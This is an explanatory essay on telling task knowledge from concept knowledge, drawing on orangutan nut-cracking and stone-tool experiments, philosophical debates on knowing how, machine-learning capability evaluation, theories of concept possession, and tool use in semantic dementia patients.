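# Does the orangutan know what a hammer is? Telling task knowledge from concept knowledge in animals and machines

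## What an orangutan's use of a hammer does and does not show

An animal, a person or a machine can succeed at a task without having the concept an onlooker would use to describe that success, and can have the concept but fail the task. Task knowledge, which philosophers often call know-how, is knowing how to bring about a result, such as opening a nut by striking it. Concept knowledge is having a concept, such as "hammer", and being able to use it in many thoughts and settings beyond one task. Adult humans usually have both. Someone who can drive a nail can usually also say what a hammer is, pick one out in a shop and think of using a rock when there is no hammer to hand. Inferring the concept from the action therefore works well enough for people, but it is risky for a subject whose mind may work differently and whom nobody can ask.

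The problem arises for patients with brain damage, apes, crows, language models and robots. A young orangutan with a wooden log is a good first case because the experiment was small and the report is detailed.

### Nuts, logs and stones

In 2007 experimenters gave four female orangutans at Leipzig zoo the chance to crack macadamia nuts with tools, as Bandini, Grossmann and colleagues (2021) report in *Naïve orangutans (Pongo abelii and Pongo pygmaeus) individually acquire nut-cracking*. Primatologists disagree over whether apes must copy nut-cracking from one another, and the experimenters wanted to see whether animals that had never watched it would work it out alone, not to study concepts. Field researchers have not seen wild orangutans crack nuts with tools, and *Impacted Bones*, a 2026 review, credits only capuchins, macaques and chimpanzees with long-term use of stones for pounding in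 the wild.

Each session began with a wooden block, two wooden logs and five macadamia nuts on the floor of an otherwise empty room. The block, which the experimenters thought of as the anvil, was 50 cm across, weighed about 50 kg and had five hollows in its top to hold nuts. The logs, which they thought of as hammers, were 55 cm long and weighed about 2.4 kg each. In the first condition, the baseline, the experimenters did not show the animals what to do and gave each of them five sessions of up to 20 minutes.

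The three adults, Dokana, Pini and Dunja, bit the nuts open, averaging 4.4 out of five per session. Padana, who was about ten, also tried to bite them open but at first failed. In her second session she tilted the 50-kilogram block, put a nut beneath it and let the block drop. She opened six nuts over the second and third sessions by dropping or rolling the block. In the fourth session she opened none this way and only one with her teeth. In the last session she opened all five with the block.

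For the second condition, the experimenters pinned the block to the floor with a heavy sliding door and gave Padana four more sessions. Within 12 minutes of the start of the first session, she was hitting a nut with a log. She laid the nuts on the floor, which was hard enough, and ignored the anvil and its carved hollows. Over the four sessions she opened 19 of 20 nuts this way, though she still tried her teeth in every session.

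In the third condition, each adult watched from the next cage while Padana cracked nuts with the logs. Each also had two logs and a fixed anvil of her own. In 15 sessions, none of them used a tool on a nut, and they kept biting the nuts instead.

Bandini and colleagues also publish an older set of observations, which co-author Martina Funk gathered at Zürich zoo in 1983 and 1984 for an unpublished thesis. Eight orangutans, in three groups, each received a short wooden hammer along with Coula nuts, Brazil nuts and coconuts, in 15 one-hour sessions. Funk filmed nothing because the equipment distracted the animals, and the tapes of her spoken notes no longer exist, so nobody can recode what she saw.

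The printed counts are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, three of the Zürich orangutans cracked nuts. According to the results text, Pongo, Adam and Radja used the hammer to crack open Coula nuts in the very first session, and seven of the eight animals eventually hammered. But in the table of individual scores, Pongo and Adam opened no nuts by hammering, and according to the discussion, Pongo only ever used the hammer on coconuts. The successes in the table belong to Rosa (30), Timor (4) and Radja (2). The table's totals are wrong for handlings of nuts (120, where the rows add up to 135) and for nuts opened (74, where they add up to 71). The column of hammering successes does add up, so the three are best taken to be Rosa, Timor and Radja. They lived in three different groups that could not see one another, so none of them had a successful hammerer to watch, though Rosa may well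 have seen Adam try.

Cracking a nut takes one tool and one kind of blow. In *Experimental investigation of orangutans’ lithic percussive and sharp stone tool behaviours*, Motes-Rodrigo, McPherron and colleagues (2022) gave five untrained orangutans a longer task, which was to strike a sharp flake off a stone and use it to cut into a food box. The orangutans had concrete hammers, a lump of chert (a flint-like stone) on a fixed platform, and boxes held shut by a rope or a stretched silicone membrane.

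Two males at Kristiansand Zoo in Norway saw no demonstrations. Both banged the hammer on the floor and walls, but neither struck the chert with it. The younger one, Loui, had already pushed a stick through the membrane in an earlier session when the experimenters left a ready-made flake in the room. He tried a piece of hose first and failed. He then fetched the flake from about a metre away, held it in his mouth and pierced the membrane with it. In a later experiment he pulled the chert off its platform and bashed it on the floor, which knocked off three sharp pieces. He left them there, although the experimenter was giving him a grape for every flake he handed over.

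At Twycross Zoo in England, three females each watched at least 27 demonstrations of the whole sequence. One of them, Molly, then struck the chert on three occasions without detaching anything. When she struck other surfaces, six pieces broke off a concrete hammer. She only licked and sniffed the pieces, though Motes-Rodrigo later found that at least two were sharp enough to cut the rope on the box.

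Between them, these orangutans struck with hammers, broke off sharp edges and pierced a membrane with a flake, but none of them made a sharp edge and then used it. The only cutting was by one animal, which pierced a membrane with a flake once. Readers might expect more from the headline of the publisher's news release, *Orangutans instinctively use hammers to strike and sharp stones to cut* (2022).

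There are mundane as well as interesting reasons why an orangutan might make a sharp stone and not cut with it. Loui had no food box in the room when he broke the chert, and his largest fragment weighed 1.9 grams. Molly did have a box with a rope to cut, so her case is more informative. Wild chimpanzees also produce stone chips, when a stone hammer misses the nut and breaks, but do not cut with them. The usual explanation, according to *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* (2023), is that their teeth are already sharp enough. One orangutan has both made and used sharp flakes. Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues recount that in an experiment R. V. S. Wright published in 1972, an orangutan named Abang struck flakes off a core and cut a rope with at least one of them. He did so after many demonstrations, and a keeper had guided his hand through the cutting at least once.

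### Four questions about Padana

Someone who watches Padana at work and says she knows what a hammer is makes four claims: that she opened nuts with the log, that she could do it reliably, that she knew how, and that she has the concept "hammer". The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

Task performance is what a subject did on a given test, under that test's conditions. Padana cracked 19 of 20 nuts. The rooms were dark and the animals' bodies often blocked the camera, but second coders who did not know the aims of the study agreed substantially with the first on the main tool behaviours (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The conditions matter because Padana had the same logs on the same floor for five baseline sessions and cracked no nuts with them.

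A subject has an ability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions, whether or not it succeeded on the test. There is good evidence that Padana can crack nuts with the logs. She did so repeatedly across four sessions and then, as the model for the adults, cracked five more this way before each demonstration session. We can only guess what she can do with other nuts or other hammers.

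In Zürich, task performance is a less reliable guide to ability. Radja hammered for 22 bouts before she opened her first nut, and Timor for 13. Adam had opened none after 18 bouts, when his record ends. He and Rosa also shared a single Coula nut per session, and she handled nuts 41 times to his nine. His failure to open a nut is therefore weak evidence of what he could have done with more nuts and more time.

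Task knowledge asks for more than a good outcome. Loui produced sharp stone pieces, but nothing suggests that he knew how to make them or was trying to: Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues think he was playing or exploring. Padana's case looks different. She placed a nut, hit it until the shell gave way, ate the kernel and began again, and when the block stopped being available she found another means to the same end. Bandini and colleagues suggest that she may have drawn on what she already knew about the task and the materials. It seems fair to say that she knew how to open a macadamia nut by striking it, even if philosophers dispute whether such knowledge is anything over and above a reliable ability. (Biologists who study learning often use "know-how" more narrowly, for the form of the actions that one animal might copy from another.)

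None of this requires the concept "hammer". Someone with that concept could apply it beyond cracking nuts. She might see that a stone of the right weight could replace the log, fetch the log to break something else, or sort striking tools from poking tools when there was nothing to strike. It is controversial how many of these abilities the concept requires. Padana's record is compatible with her having all of them, but equally compatible with her knowing only, roughly, "bring something heavy down on the nut".

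That smaller rule covers both the block and the log. It also accounts for what seems oddest to a human, that she used the anvil as a hammer and never as an anvil. "Anvil" and "hammer" were the experimenters' names for the objects, and the keepers had never known her to use a tool on a nut. She had no idea of the block's intended purpose, so using it as a hammer didn't require the insight to see past that purpose.

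The adults' refusal to hammer also does little to settle whether they know what a hammer is. Psychologists and linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion under particular limits. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does, and points out that a creature can share our knowledge and still behave unlike us. Competence also differs from ability, which is what a subject would do if conditions were right, because competence is what underlies the behavior and can include a skill, a body of knowledge or a concept.

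In a total of 30 sessions, Dokana, Pini and Dunja never hit a nut with a log. An orangutan with a rich concept of hammers might have done the same, because biting already opened almost nine in ten nuts.

Bandini and colleagues favour this explanation, and their Zürich results give it some support. The Zürich apes had coula nuts, which are harder than macadamias, and adults there did take up the hammer, especially Rosa, who was in her mid-twenties. Pongo, the only Zürich orangutan that could bite coula nuts open from the start, kept biting them. Other explanations remain possible. Older apes may be slower to drop a familiar method, may pay little attention to what a youngster does, or may be past the age for learning the skill. These all explain why three animals did not learn a technique, and even the correct one would not show whether they know what a hammer is. An animal could fail to learn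 nut-cracking because she cannot aim a log, and still know what the log is for.

A transfer test is a better tool. It changes a learned task so that applying the concept and following a narrower rule should give different results. Povinelli and Henley (2020) trace a shift in research on tool use to Elisabetta Visalberghi's studies of captive capuchin monkeys. Those studies aimed to distinguish the kinds of causal information an animal relies on, whereas many field reports describe only what animals do with their tools.

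When the experimenters in Leipzig locked the block, they came close to running a transfer test, although they had another purpose. If Padana had learned only a rule about that block, she would have had no other rule to use. She turned to the log in under 12 minutes, so either her rule already covered more than the block or she learned a new one during the test. In either case, she could have been using the concept of a hammer or only the rule "bring something heavy down".

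Loui's use of the flake also looks like transfer, from a stick to a stone. Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues describe him as identifying the sharp stone as a cutting tool, but the flake was the only loose stone they had put in the room. If they had put a blunt stone of the same size next to it, his choice would have given some evidence of whether sharpness mattered to him. Kanzi, a bonobo in an earlier project, did face such a choice, with one sharp stone among five, but only while he was being trained to pick the sharp one.

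Researchers have offered other primates choices between hammers of different weights. A similar test for Padana could offer her a hollow log that looked just like her hammer and a stone that weighed the same as the hammer. If she took the log, she would likely be following a rule about appearances. If she took the stone, that would rule out such a rule, but she might be looking for "something heavy" rather than a "hammer". Distinguishing between those two would require a different task, such as driving in a peg, with her hammer out of sight in the next room. Bandini and colleagues ran no such tests and had no reason to, since an untrained animal hitting a nut with a log was enough to answer their question about copying.

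## Knowing how, being able and possessing a concept

Padana, the young orangutan who opened macadamia nuts with a log, seems to know how to open them. Some philosophers think such knowledge is a kind of skill, while others think it is knowledge of a fact, in her case the fact that hitting a nut with a log is a way for her to open it. To know that fact, Padana must be able to think about logs, nuts and opening in some way. So if know-how is knowledge of facts, anyone who accepts that she knows how to open nuts must also accept that she has a few concepts.

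### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is not knowing facts about it. He was attacking the "intellectualist legend", his name for the idea that people act intelligently by first considering some truth and then applying it. He pointed out that considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent thought, that thought would need another before it, and nobody could ever start.

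In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's argument starts from three assumptions: anyone who acts is using knowledge of how to act, this know-how is knowledge of a proposition, and using such knowledge requires contemplating the proposition. Contemplating is itself an action, so it requires know-how too, and therefore contemplating another proposition, and so on without end. People do manage to act, so at least one assumption is false. Ryle rejected the assumption that know-how is knowledge of a proposition.

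Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject a different premise of Ryle's regress. Following Carl Ginet, they say that only intentional actions draw on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it. If contemplation can happen unintentionally, it needs no know-how, and the regress stops. Ginet doubted that contemplation was necessary at all, since people open doors without putting into words that turning the knob and pushing will open them. Alva Noë criticizes Stanley and Williamson in *Against Intellectualism* (2005), but he doesn't defend Ryle's regress either, though he thinks a similar argument works.

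If Ryle's defenders drop contemplation from his argument and say only that using one's knowledge of a fact requires know-how, then using know-how presumably requires further know-how, and Ryle faces a regress too.

Ryle had another version of the argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll, that does not depend on contemplation. A student understands the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He accepts this too, and still does not see that the conclusion follows. More facts of the same sort will not help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference. Stanley could answer that the student does not really understand "if", since understanding it would dispose him to draw the conclusion. That answer depends on a disputed theory of meaning, and it makes an ability part of understanding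 a fact, which is much of what Ryle wanted.

Stanley and Williamson base their own view on the way people talk. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows an answer to the question of where to find one. They argue that, in the same way, knowing how to do something is knowing an answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. This means knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. One answer is enough, so a cook who knows one recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta, and Padana would need to know only one way of opening nuts to know how to open them.

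The obvious objection is that this knowledge is too easy to acquire. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her but would still drown. Stanley has suggested that the beginner lacks a fact about what he can do now, without further training. Ephraim Glick's counterexample is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that she can swim that way with her body exactly as it is, but she would still drown.

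Stanley and Williamson's main answer is that a person who knows how to swim thinks of the way of swimming in a special, practical manner, which watching and pointing do not provide. John Koethe suspects that this reintroduces know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend the idea by comparing this way of thinking to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out, and someone who thinks of swimming practically has broken it down into movements she can already make.

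Pavese's version brings the two camps much closer together. If thinking of a task practically means being able to carry out its parts, then both camps expect the same behaviour from someone who knows how to swim. They still disagree over whether her state is also knowledge of a fact, which we can't settle by watching Padana hit nuts.

Critics also say that the factual view requires too much of animals and babies, which can do things without the concepts needed for knowing facts. Stanley and Williamson reply that people routinely say a dog knows its owner is arriving, and so already credit dogs with such concepts. This is weak support, because it shows only how people describe dogs, and the worry about Padana is that such descriptions may credit an animal with too much. According to the encyclopedia, the reply is less plausible for ants, which seem to know how to carry food home. One suggestion,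 along lines proposed by John McDowell, is that the state behind an ant's behaviour differs in kind from human know-how, though the two look alike in being directed at a goal.

### Knowing how without being able, and being able without knowing how

A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, yet she still seems to know how. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that he cannot do himself. *Know-How and Concept Possession* (Bengson and Moffett, 2007) adds the example of Irina, a figure skater who knows how to do a quintuple Salchow, a jump with five turns in the air, but cannot do one. If these descriptions are right, know-how does not require ability, which counts against Ryle's view.

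His defenders say that the pianist keeps a general ability to play and has lost only the means of exercising it. How convincing this is depends on whether "suitable conditions" can include having arms, which is a larger condition than having a piano. The defenders say the instructor knows how one does the stunt, which is different from knowing how to do it himself. Russian marks a similar difference with two verbs, so a speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how one plays the piano (*znaet kak*) but does not know how to play it (*ne umeyet*). The same distinction can apply to the skater. On this view, none of the three cases is a clear example of a person who knows how to do something herself but lacks the ability in every sense.

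People who have the ability but not the knowledge are easier to find. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She therefore annoys him every time she tries, even though she does not know how to.

In 2009 Bengson and Moffett, joined by Jennifer Wright, gave Irina the opposite problem to her first one. As *One More Twist* (2019) retells the story, she is a novice with the wrong idea of what a Salchow is. She also has a neurological abnormality that alters both her movements and her sense of them, so whenever she tries to do a Salchow, she lands a real one. Bengson, Moffett and Wright surveyed people about the case, and the vast majority judged that Irina is able to do the jump but does not know how to do it.

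Irina's false belief about her own movements can't be the whole reason. Ball players make quick eye movements that jump ahead of a ball in flight, although they believe they are watching it the whole way, and nobody concludes that they don't know how to catch. The difference may be that a ball player's eye movements are part of a skill developed through practice at catching, whereas Irina succeeds because a fault in her nervous system happens to cancel out a mistake in her beliefs. Many philosophers hold that a person knows how to do something if and only if she has the ability to do it intentionally. By that standard Susie doesn't know how, because the tapping that produces her success is not part of her plan. Irina's case is less clear, since she does intend to do a Salchow.

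Padana seems unlike Susie and Irina, because she opened the nut with the blow she was aiming. Whether she found the method by luck is a separate question. Yuri Cath describes a man who learns to change a light bulb from the one accurate set of instructions in a book full of deliberate errors. Intuitively, the man still knows how to change a bulb. Luck of this kind normally stops a true belief from being knowledge, so Cath takes the case as evidence against Stanley and Williamson. Intuitions about the case vary, and an experimental study of them gave mixed results.

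In another of Bengson and Moffett's cases, a swimmer from the tropics can make swimming motions, which are a way of escaping from an avalanche. If she has no idea what snow or an avalanche is, she does not know how to escape from one. On this view, know-how requires some conception of what one is doing. To know how to open the nut, Padana would presumably need some conception of the nut and of getting it open. That would not have to include a conception of hammers, just as a person who opens a door with her elbow does not need a concept of elbows as door-openers.

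### When a machine has a capability

People who test machine-learning models regularly face the gap between performance and ability, but for a long time they had no agreed account of what they were testing for. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose an account adapted from an old analysis of human ability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to do X.

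A language model may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so Harding and Sharadin replace trying with something an experimenter can check. On their definition, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of test items whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each next word. They correspond to the lighting in their running example of a man sorting vases in a room.

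A man called Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but he may still be unable to detect forgeries. Perhaps he has seen all these vases before and remembers the labels, or is separating battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be battered. Models can also succeed at a task without using the ability it is meant to test. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer without adding the numbers.

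Harding and Sharadin test what an output is directed at by changing the question. The answer should change only if the change to the question matters to the task. If a model is adding, its answer to "23 + 34" should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to say 57 fails this test because it still says 57 when 24 replaces 23. An evaluator discards the answers that fail, measures how often the model is right on the rest, and repeats the process under several sets of background conditions.

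The three adult orangutans at Leipzig never hit a nut with a log, so an evaluator testing their ability to hammer would discard all their sessions and have nothing to score. That seems right. Read strictly, though, the definition implies that they are expert at hammering, because "whenever she tries, she succeeds" is true of an animal that never tries. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by warning evaluators not to make claims about an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of items.

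A person or a model can also have a capability in this sense without knowing how to do the task. Irina would pass the check, because she successfully does a Salchow however the request is worded, and does something else when asked for a different jump. Yet most people said she doesn't know how to do a Salchow. So a model could have every capability on an evaluator's list, and it would still be an open question whether it knows how to do those things.

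Harding and Sharadin concede that their check has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the wording matters. Changing the input also cannot distinguish between two capacities that would lead to the same behaviour under all conditions, as real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together might. In such cases, they think researchers may have to examine the model's internal states.

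*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition, along with the distinction between having a capability and successfully showing it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a benchmark score is an inference, not a direct measurement, because nobody can read a score as evidence of capability without a theory of what being capable means. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the assumptions in the evaluator's statistical model.

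*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on psychological testing to define a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The property comes in degrees, and more of it always means more success. Trying is not part of the definition. The paper distinguishes capabilities from "propensities", which are what a system tends to do. A propensity can have an ideal range, outside which too little or too much is harmful. This distinction fits the Leipzig adults, whose biting was a propensity.

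There is still disagreement over whether success is evidence of understanding or is understanding itself. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations and gets 83 per cent of the test items right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, but gets only 76 per cent because it ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding is performance on the test, but someone who thinks understanding depends on what is inside a system will favour EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

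Chen and colleagues do not take sides. If the question is about concepts, EQUATION has the better claim to having one, because the formula gives an answer for any time, while the table covers only the times listed in it. A tester could discover this from behaviour alone by asking about times missing from the table, so the example discredits only a score on one fixed set of questions.

### What it takes to have a concept

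A creature with the concept "hammer" should at least be able to sort hammers reliably from other things. This is a weak requirement, since a vending machine sorts coins, so psychologists usually add that the sorting must extend to new examples. Vonk (2002), in *Can Orangutans and Gorillas Acquire Concepts for Social Relationships?*, describes a "true" concept as a general rule that works in new circumstances and does not depend on associations between particular items.

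Vonk rewarded two orangutans and a gorilla at Toronto Zoo for touching photographs of mothers with their offspring rather than photographs of other individuals, pairs or groups. Training began with photographs of orangutans. Once an ape got at least eight out of ten right in two sessions running, Vonk moved it on to new photographs, first of more orangutans, then of gorillas, other primates and finally non-primates. All three apes did better than chance in their first sessions with the new sets.

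This is a good transfer test, but the apes could have passed it without a concept of motherhood. Every mother is an adult female, and Vonk's statistics imply that only about a third of the other photographs showed one. An ape that touched whichever photograph showed an adult female, and guessed when both did, would average about 83 per cent. Vonk checked several such cues and found that only the presence of an adult female affected the orangutans' choices. In a later experiment the apes also matched photographs by four different relationships at better than chance, so the cue may not fully explain their performance. Vonk concluded that they "might be sensitive" to abstract concepts.

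In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Colin Allen proposes a standard stricter than sorting. He thinks it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept if it systematically tells some instances from non-instances, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and can learn to do better as a result. An ape would meet this standard if it picked up a rotten branch to use as a hammer, felt how light it was, put it down and then avoided rotten branches. The proposal is attractive because an animal that notices its mistake must have some grasp of what it was looking for, beyond the appearance that misled it. But an animal can also drop a branch because the branch didn't work, without registering that it had miscategorized it, and an experimenter would need a way to tell the two cases apart.

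Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels set different conditions in *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007). The animal must be able to recognise objects and properties again as the same. Its response must not depend wholly on the stimulus, so it must be able to attend to different properties of the same object on different occasions. It must also place the property in a small network of related ones, for instance by treating red as one colour among others. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained to answer spoken questions. Alex could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on which she asked about.

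In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement for thought, the generality constraint. Whoever can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". If Padana can think that the log is heavy and that the nut is hard, she must also be able to think that the log is hard and that the nut is heavy. Evans reasoned that thinking the log is heavy takes two abilities, one for thinking about the log and one for thinking about being heavy. If these abilities are separate, she can use each in other thoughts. If she can't, she has only an undivided reaction to a heavy log, not a thought with parts. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a log is a prime number.

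Peter Carruthers objects that a thought can have separate parts even if those parts can be recombined in only some ways. In a 2009 paper on the concepts of invertebrates, he weakens the constraint so that a creature that can think "a is F" need only be able to think some other things about a, and to think of some other things that they are F. He argues that honeybees qualify, since they can combine information about direction and distance with different sorts of target. Anyone who finds it absurd to credit a bee with concepts will take this as a reason to keep Evans's stronger version. But few people have shown that they can think every sensible combination of their concepts, and that version may be an ideal that human thinkers only approach.

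Elisabeth Camp seeks a middle position in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). On her account, a thinker with concepts can entertain many of the possible recombinations of its concepts, and can do so when it is not facing the situation it is thinking about. Both abilities come in degrees. Means-end reasoning is a modest example of the second, since an animal working out how to get food has to represent a state of affairs that does not exist yet. Camp's account explains why an ape that collects a hammer in the morning for nuts it will find in the afternoon would be much more impressive than one that grabs a hammer lying next to a nut.

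Donald Davidson held that no creature without language has any concepts. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discusses a dog that has chased a cat and is barking up an oak tree. To believe that the cat went up a tree, Davidson says, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow and that they burn. He then argues that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, and to be surprised is to realise that something one believed was false. This requires understanding the difference between what one thinks and how things are, which he thought creatures could come to understand only by talking to one another.

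Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove this last step. The step before it is also open to doubt. Allen's standard describes an animal that finds out it was wrong and adjusts, and it isn't clear why the animal would need the general idea of a false belief to do that. Davidson's view also implies that babies have no concepts, which makes it hard to say what they use when they begin to learn words.

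Of the requirements for possessing a concept, language is the one that language models come closest to meeting, since they produce it fluently, and the one that Padana is furthest from meeting. It would be hasty to infer from this fluency that the models have concepts as people do. Replying to the philosopher Sarah Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that such models lack much of what human concepts work with. For example, they lack many of the specialised systems that people use for simulating events, and they do not seem to have a map of the space around them.

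Tyler Burge complicates all these accounts. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he imagines a man who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and one day tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the man is wrong about what it is, but he still has the concept. He fears that he has *arthritis* in his thigh, and when the doctor corrects him, he accepts that his fear was mistaken. He can think about arthritis despite misunderstanding it because he uses a word whose meaning he shares with others and is willing to be corrected. Similarly, someone who believes that every hammer has a steel head has a false belief about hammers, not a private concept. A person can therefore fail a test of understanding and still possess the concept. Padana can't rely on a shared word in this way unless she belongs to a community that has one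 for hammers, so a gap in her understanding is stronger evidence that she lacks the concept.

The table applies each account to "hammer".

| Account | What Padana would have to do | Does her record show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sorting | Pick out things that would serve as hammers, including new ones, and leave the rest | Barely. She struck nuts with both kinds of heavy object in the room, and there were no bad hammers to reject |
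| Allen | Notice that she had chosen a poor hammer, and choose better next time | No. Either log would do, so she had no wrong choice to correct |
| Newen and Bartels | Recognise hammers again, attend to a log's weight on one occasion and its length on another, and treat hammers as one sort of tool among others | In part. She went back to the logs session after session, but nobody tested the rest |
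| Carruthers | Think something else about the log, and think of something else as a hammer | Perhaps. She used the block and then the log, though one undivided habit could cover both |
| Camp | Think about the log as a hammer in many connections, including when there is no nut to crack | No. The logs and the nuts were always in front of her together |
| Evans | Combine "hammer" with everything else she can think about, wherever the result makes sense | No. Four sessions of nut-cracking could not show this |
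| Davidson | Have a language, and understand that she could be wrong about whether something is a hammer | No |
| Burge | Share a word or sign for hammers with others, and accept correction about it | No. She had no such sign in the experiment |

Most of the "no" answers reflect missing tests rather than failed ones. An experimenter could collect the evidence that Allen's account requires in an afternoon, with a few rotten logs. On Evans's account, even a long series of successes would only make it more probable that the animal has the concept, because the number of combinations to test grows with every concept the animal has.

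### What "hammer" adds to "thing that strikes"

An orangutan could meet every condition in the table for some concept without having the concept "hammer". It might instead have the concept "thing that strikes hard", which applies to a different set of objects. A falling rock strikes hard but is not a hammer, and a shoe does not become a hammer when someone knocks in a tack with the heel. A hammer is still a hammer if it has never left its packaging, or if its handle has split and it can no longer strike anything.

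Part of the difference is function. A hammer is *for* striking, so it can work well or badly, and it can malfunction. A shoe used to drive tacks is not a faulty hammer when its heel comes off, because driving tacks was never its function. Somebody with the concept must therefore be able to distinguish what a thing is for from both what it is doing now and what it can do.

The usual explanation of an object's function is that someone made it for a purpose. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts* (1996) that people count something as a chair if they think its maker intended it to be a chair and succeeded. By that standard, a person who sees a hammer as a hammer is thinking about the intentions of someone she has probably never met, which is a lot to expect of an ape. Bloom's standard also makes the Leipzig experiment a poor test of the concept, since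 only the experimenters thought of Padana's logs as hammers. The wooden hammers at Zürich are a better case because somebody had made them to be hammers.

A tool may not need a maker to have a function. Wild chimpanzees return to the same stones to crack nuts, and such a stone is arguably for cracking nuts because of its history of use, although nobody shaped it. An ape might then grasp a tool's function without thinking about its manufacture, and experimenters have looked for signs of this in several species. One could start testing Padana by splitting her log so that it no longer worked. If she looked for a sound one, she might be treating the split log as a broken hammer, or she might only have learned that split logs don't open nuts.

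## Human patients in whom tool skill and tool knowledge come apart

Nobody can ask Padana what the log is for, but a neurologist can ask a patient what a hammer is for and then watch the patient try to use one. Some patients with brain damage have lost much of what they knew about tools, and others can no longer use tools even though their muscles work. If tool skill and the concept of a tool were the same thing, these two losses would always occur together.

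Neuropsychologists divide knowledge of tools into several kinds, and *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* (Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues, 2014) describes three. Semantic knowledge covers what a tool is for and where it belongs, for instance that a hammer is used with a nail and kept in a workshop. Sensorimotor knowledge, also called manipulation knowledge, covers the movements, such as the wide swing of the elbow in hammering. Mechanical knowledge covers how the physical properties of objects relate to one another, such as that a hammer has to be heavier than the nail. The concept "hammer" depends heavily on semantic knowledge, while "thing that strikes hard" may need only mechanical knowledge.

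### Patients who lose the concept

Semantic dementia is a degenerative disease in which the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, shrink and patients gradually lose their knowledge of the world. They speak fluently but fall back on words like "thing", and they stop recognising what objects are. According to the review *Frontotemporal Dementias*, they also do badly on nonverbal tests, which suggests that they are losing concepts as well as language.

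Clinicians had noticed that these patients often cope well at home and use objects they seem to know little about. In *The Role of Conceptual Knowledge in Object Use*, Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues (2000) tested nine patients with 20 everyday objects. The patients named the objects, matched pictures to test their knowledge of them, and showed how to use them. All but the mildest case had significant trouble with naming and matching. Their use of the objects was also markedly impaired, and it correlated strongly with their knowledge. In a few instances, a patient used an object properly after scoring no better than chance on the matching tasks. Most of those objects have a shape or appearance that suggests their use, and in other cases the patient worked out the use by trial and error.

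Using a tool without knowing what it is turned out to be the exception. The correlation between tool knowledge and tool use does not prove that use depends on the concept, because a patient whose disease is further advanced might do worse at everything. Stronger evidence is that patients tend to fail with the same objects on both kinds of test. The Psychologist describes a study led by Corbett in which patients with semantic dementia who had trouble matching a picture to the word "hammer" also had trouble miming the use of a hammer. General decline would produce this pattern only if some objects were harder than others on every test, which is possible because familiar objects are easier both to name and to use.

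Familiarity may also explain why the patients seem so capable at home. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of personal familiarity and context on object use*, tested two people with severe semantic loss on objects they still used regularly. Each demonstrated the use of their own object, of another that looked similar and of a third that looked different. Both did significantly better with their own objects than with the different-looking ones, and one also did worse with the similar-looking ones. Testing them at home rather than in the laboratory made no difference.

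Someone who can use her own tin opener but not her neighbour's has a skill tied to one object, and most accounts of concepts require more generality. Bozeat and colleagues conclude that repeated experience maintains the right response to an object even when the concept has badly degraded. Julie Snowden's team had earlier found the same advantage for personal objects in a patient called KE, but thought that repeated use helped to preserve the object's meaning. On Snowden's view, the patient's own tin opener still gives her access to part of the concept.

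Several of the nine patients also still took part successfully in sports and pastimes that require equipment. Graham, Lambon Ralph and Hodges (1997), in *Determining the Impact of Autobiographical Experience on "Meaning"*, tested two people with semantic dementia on their knowledge of sports and found that they knew no more about the sports they played than about others. Playing had preserved their skill but not their general knowledge of the game, though it might have preserved some narrower understanding that the questions did not test.

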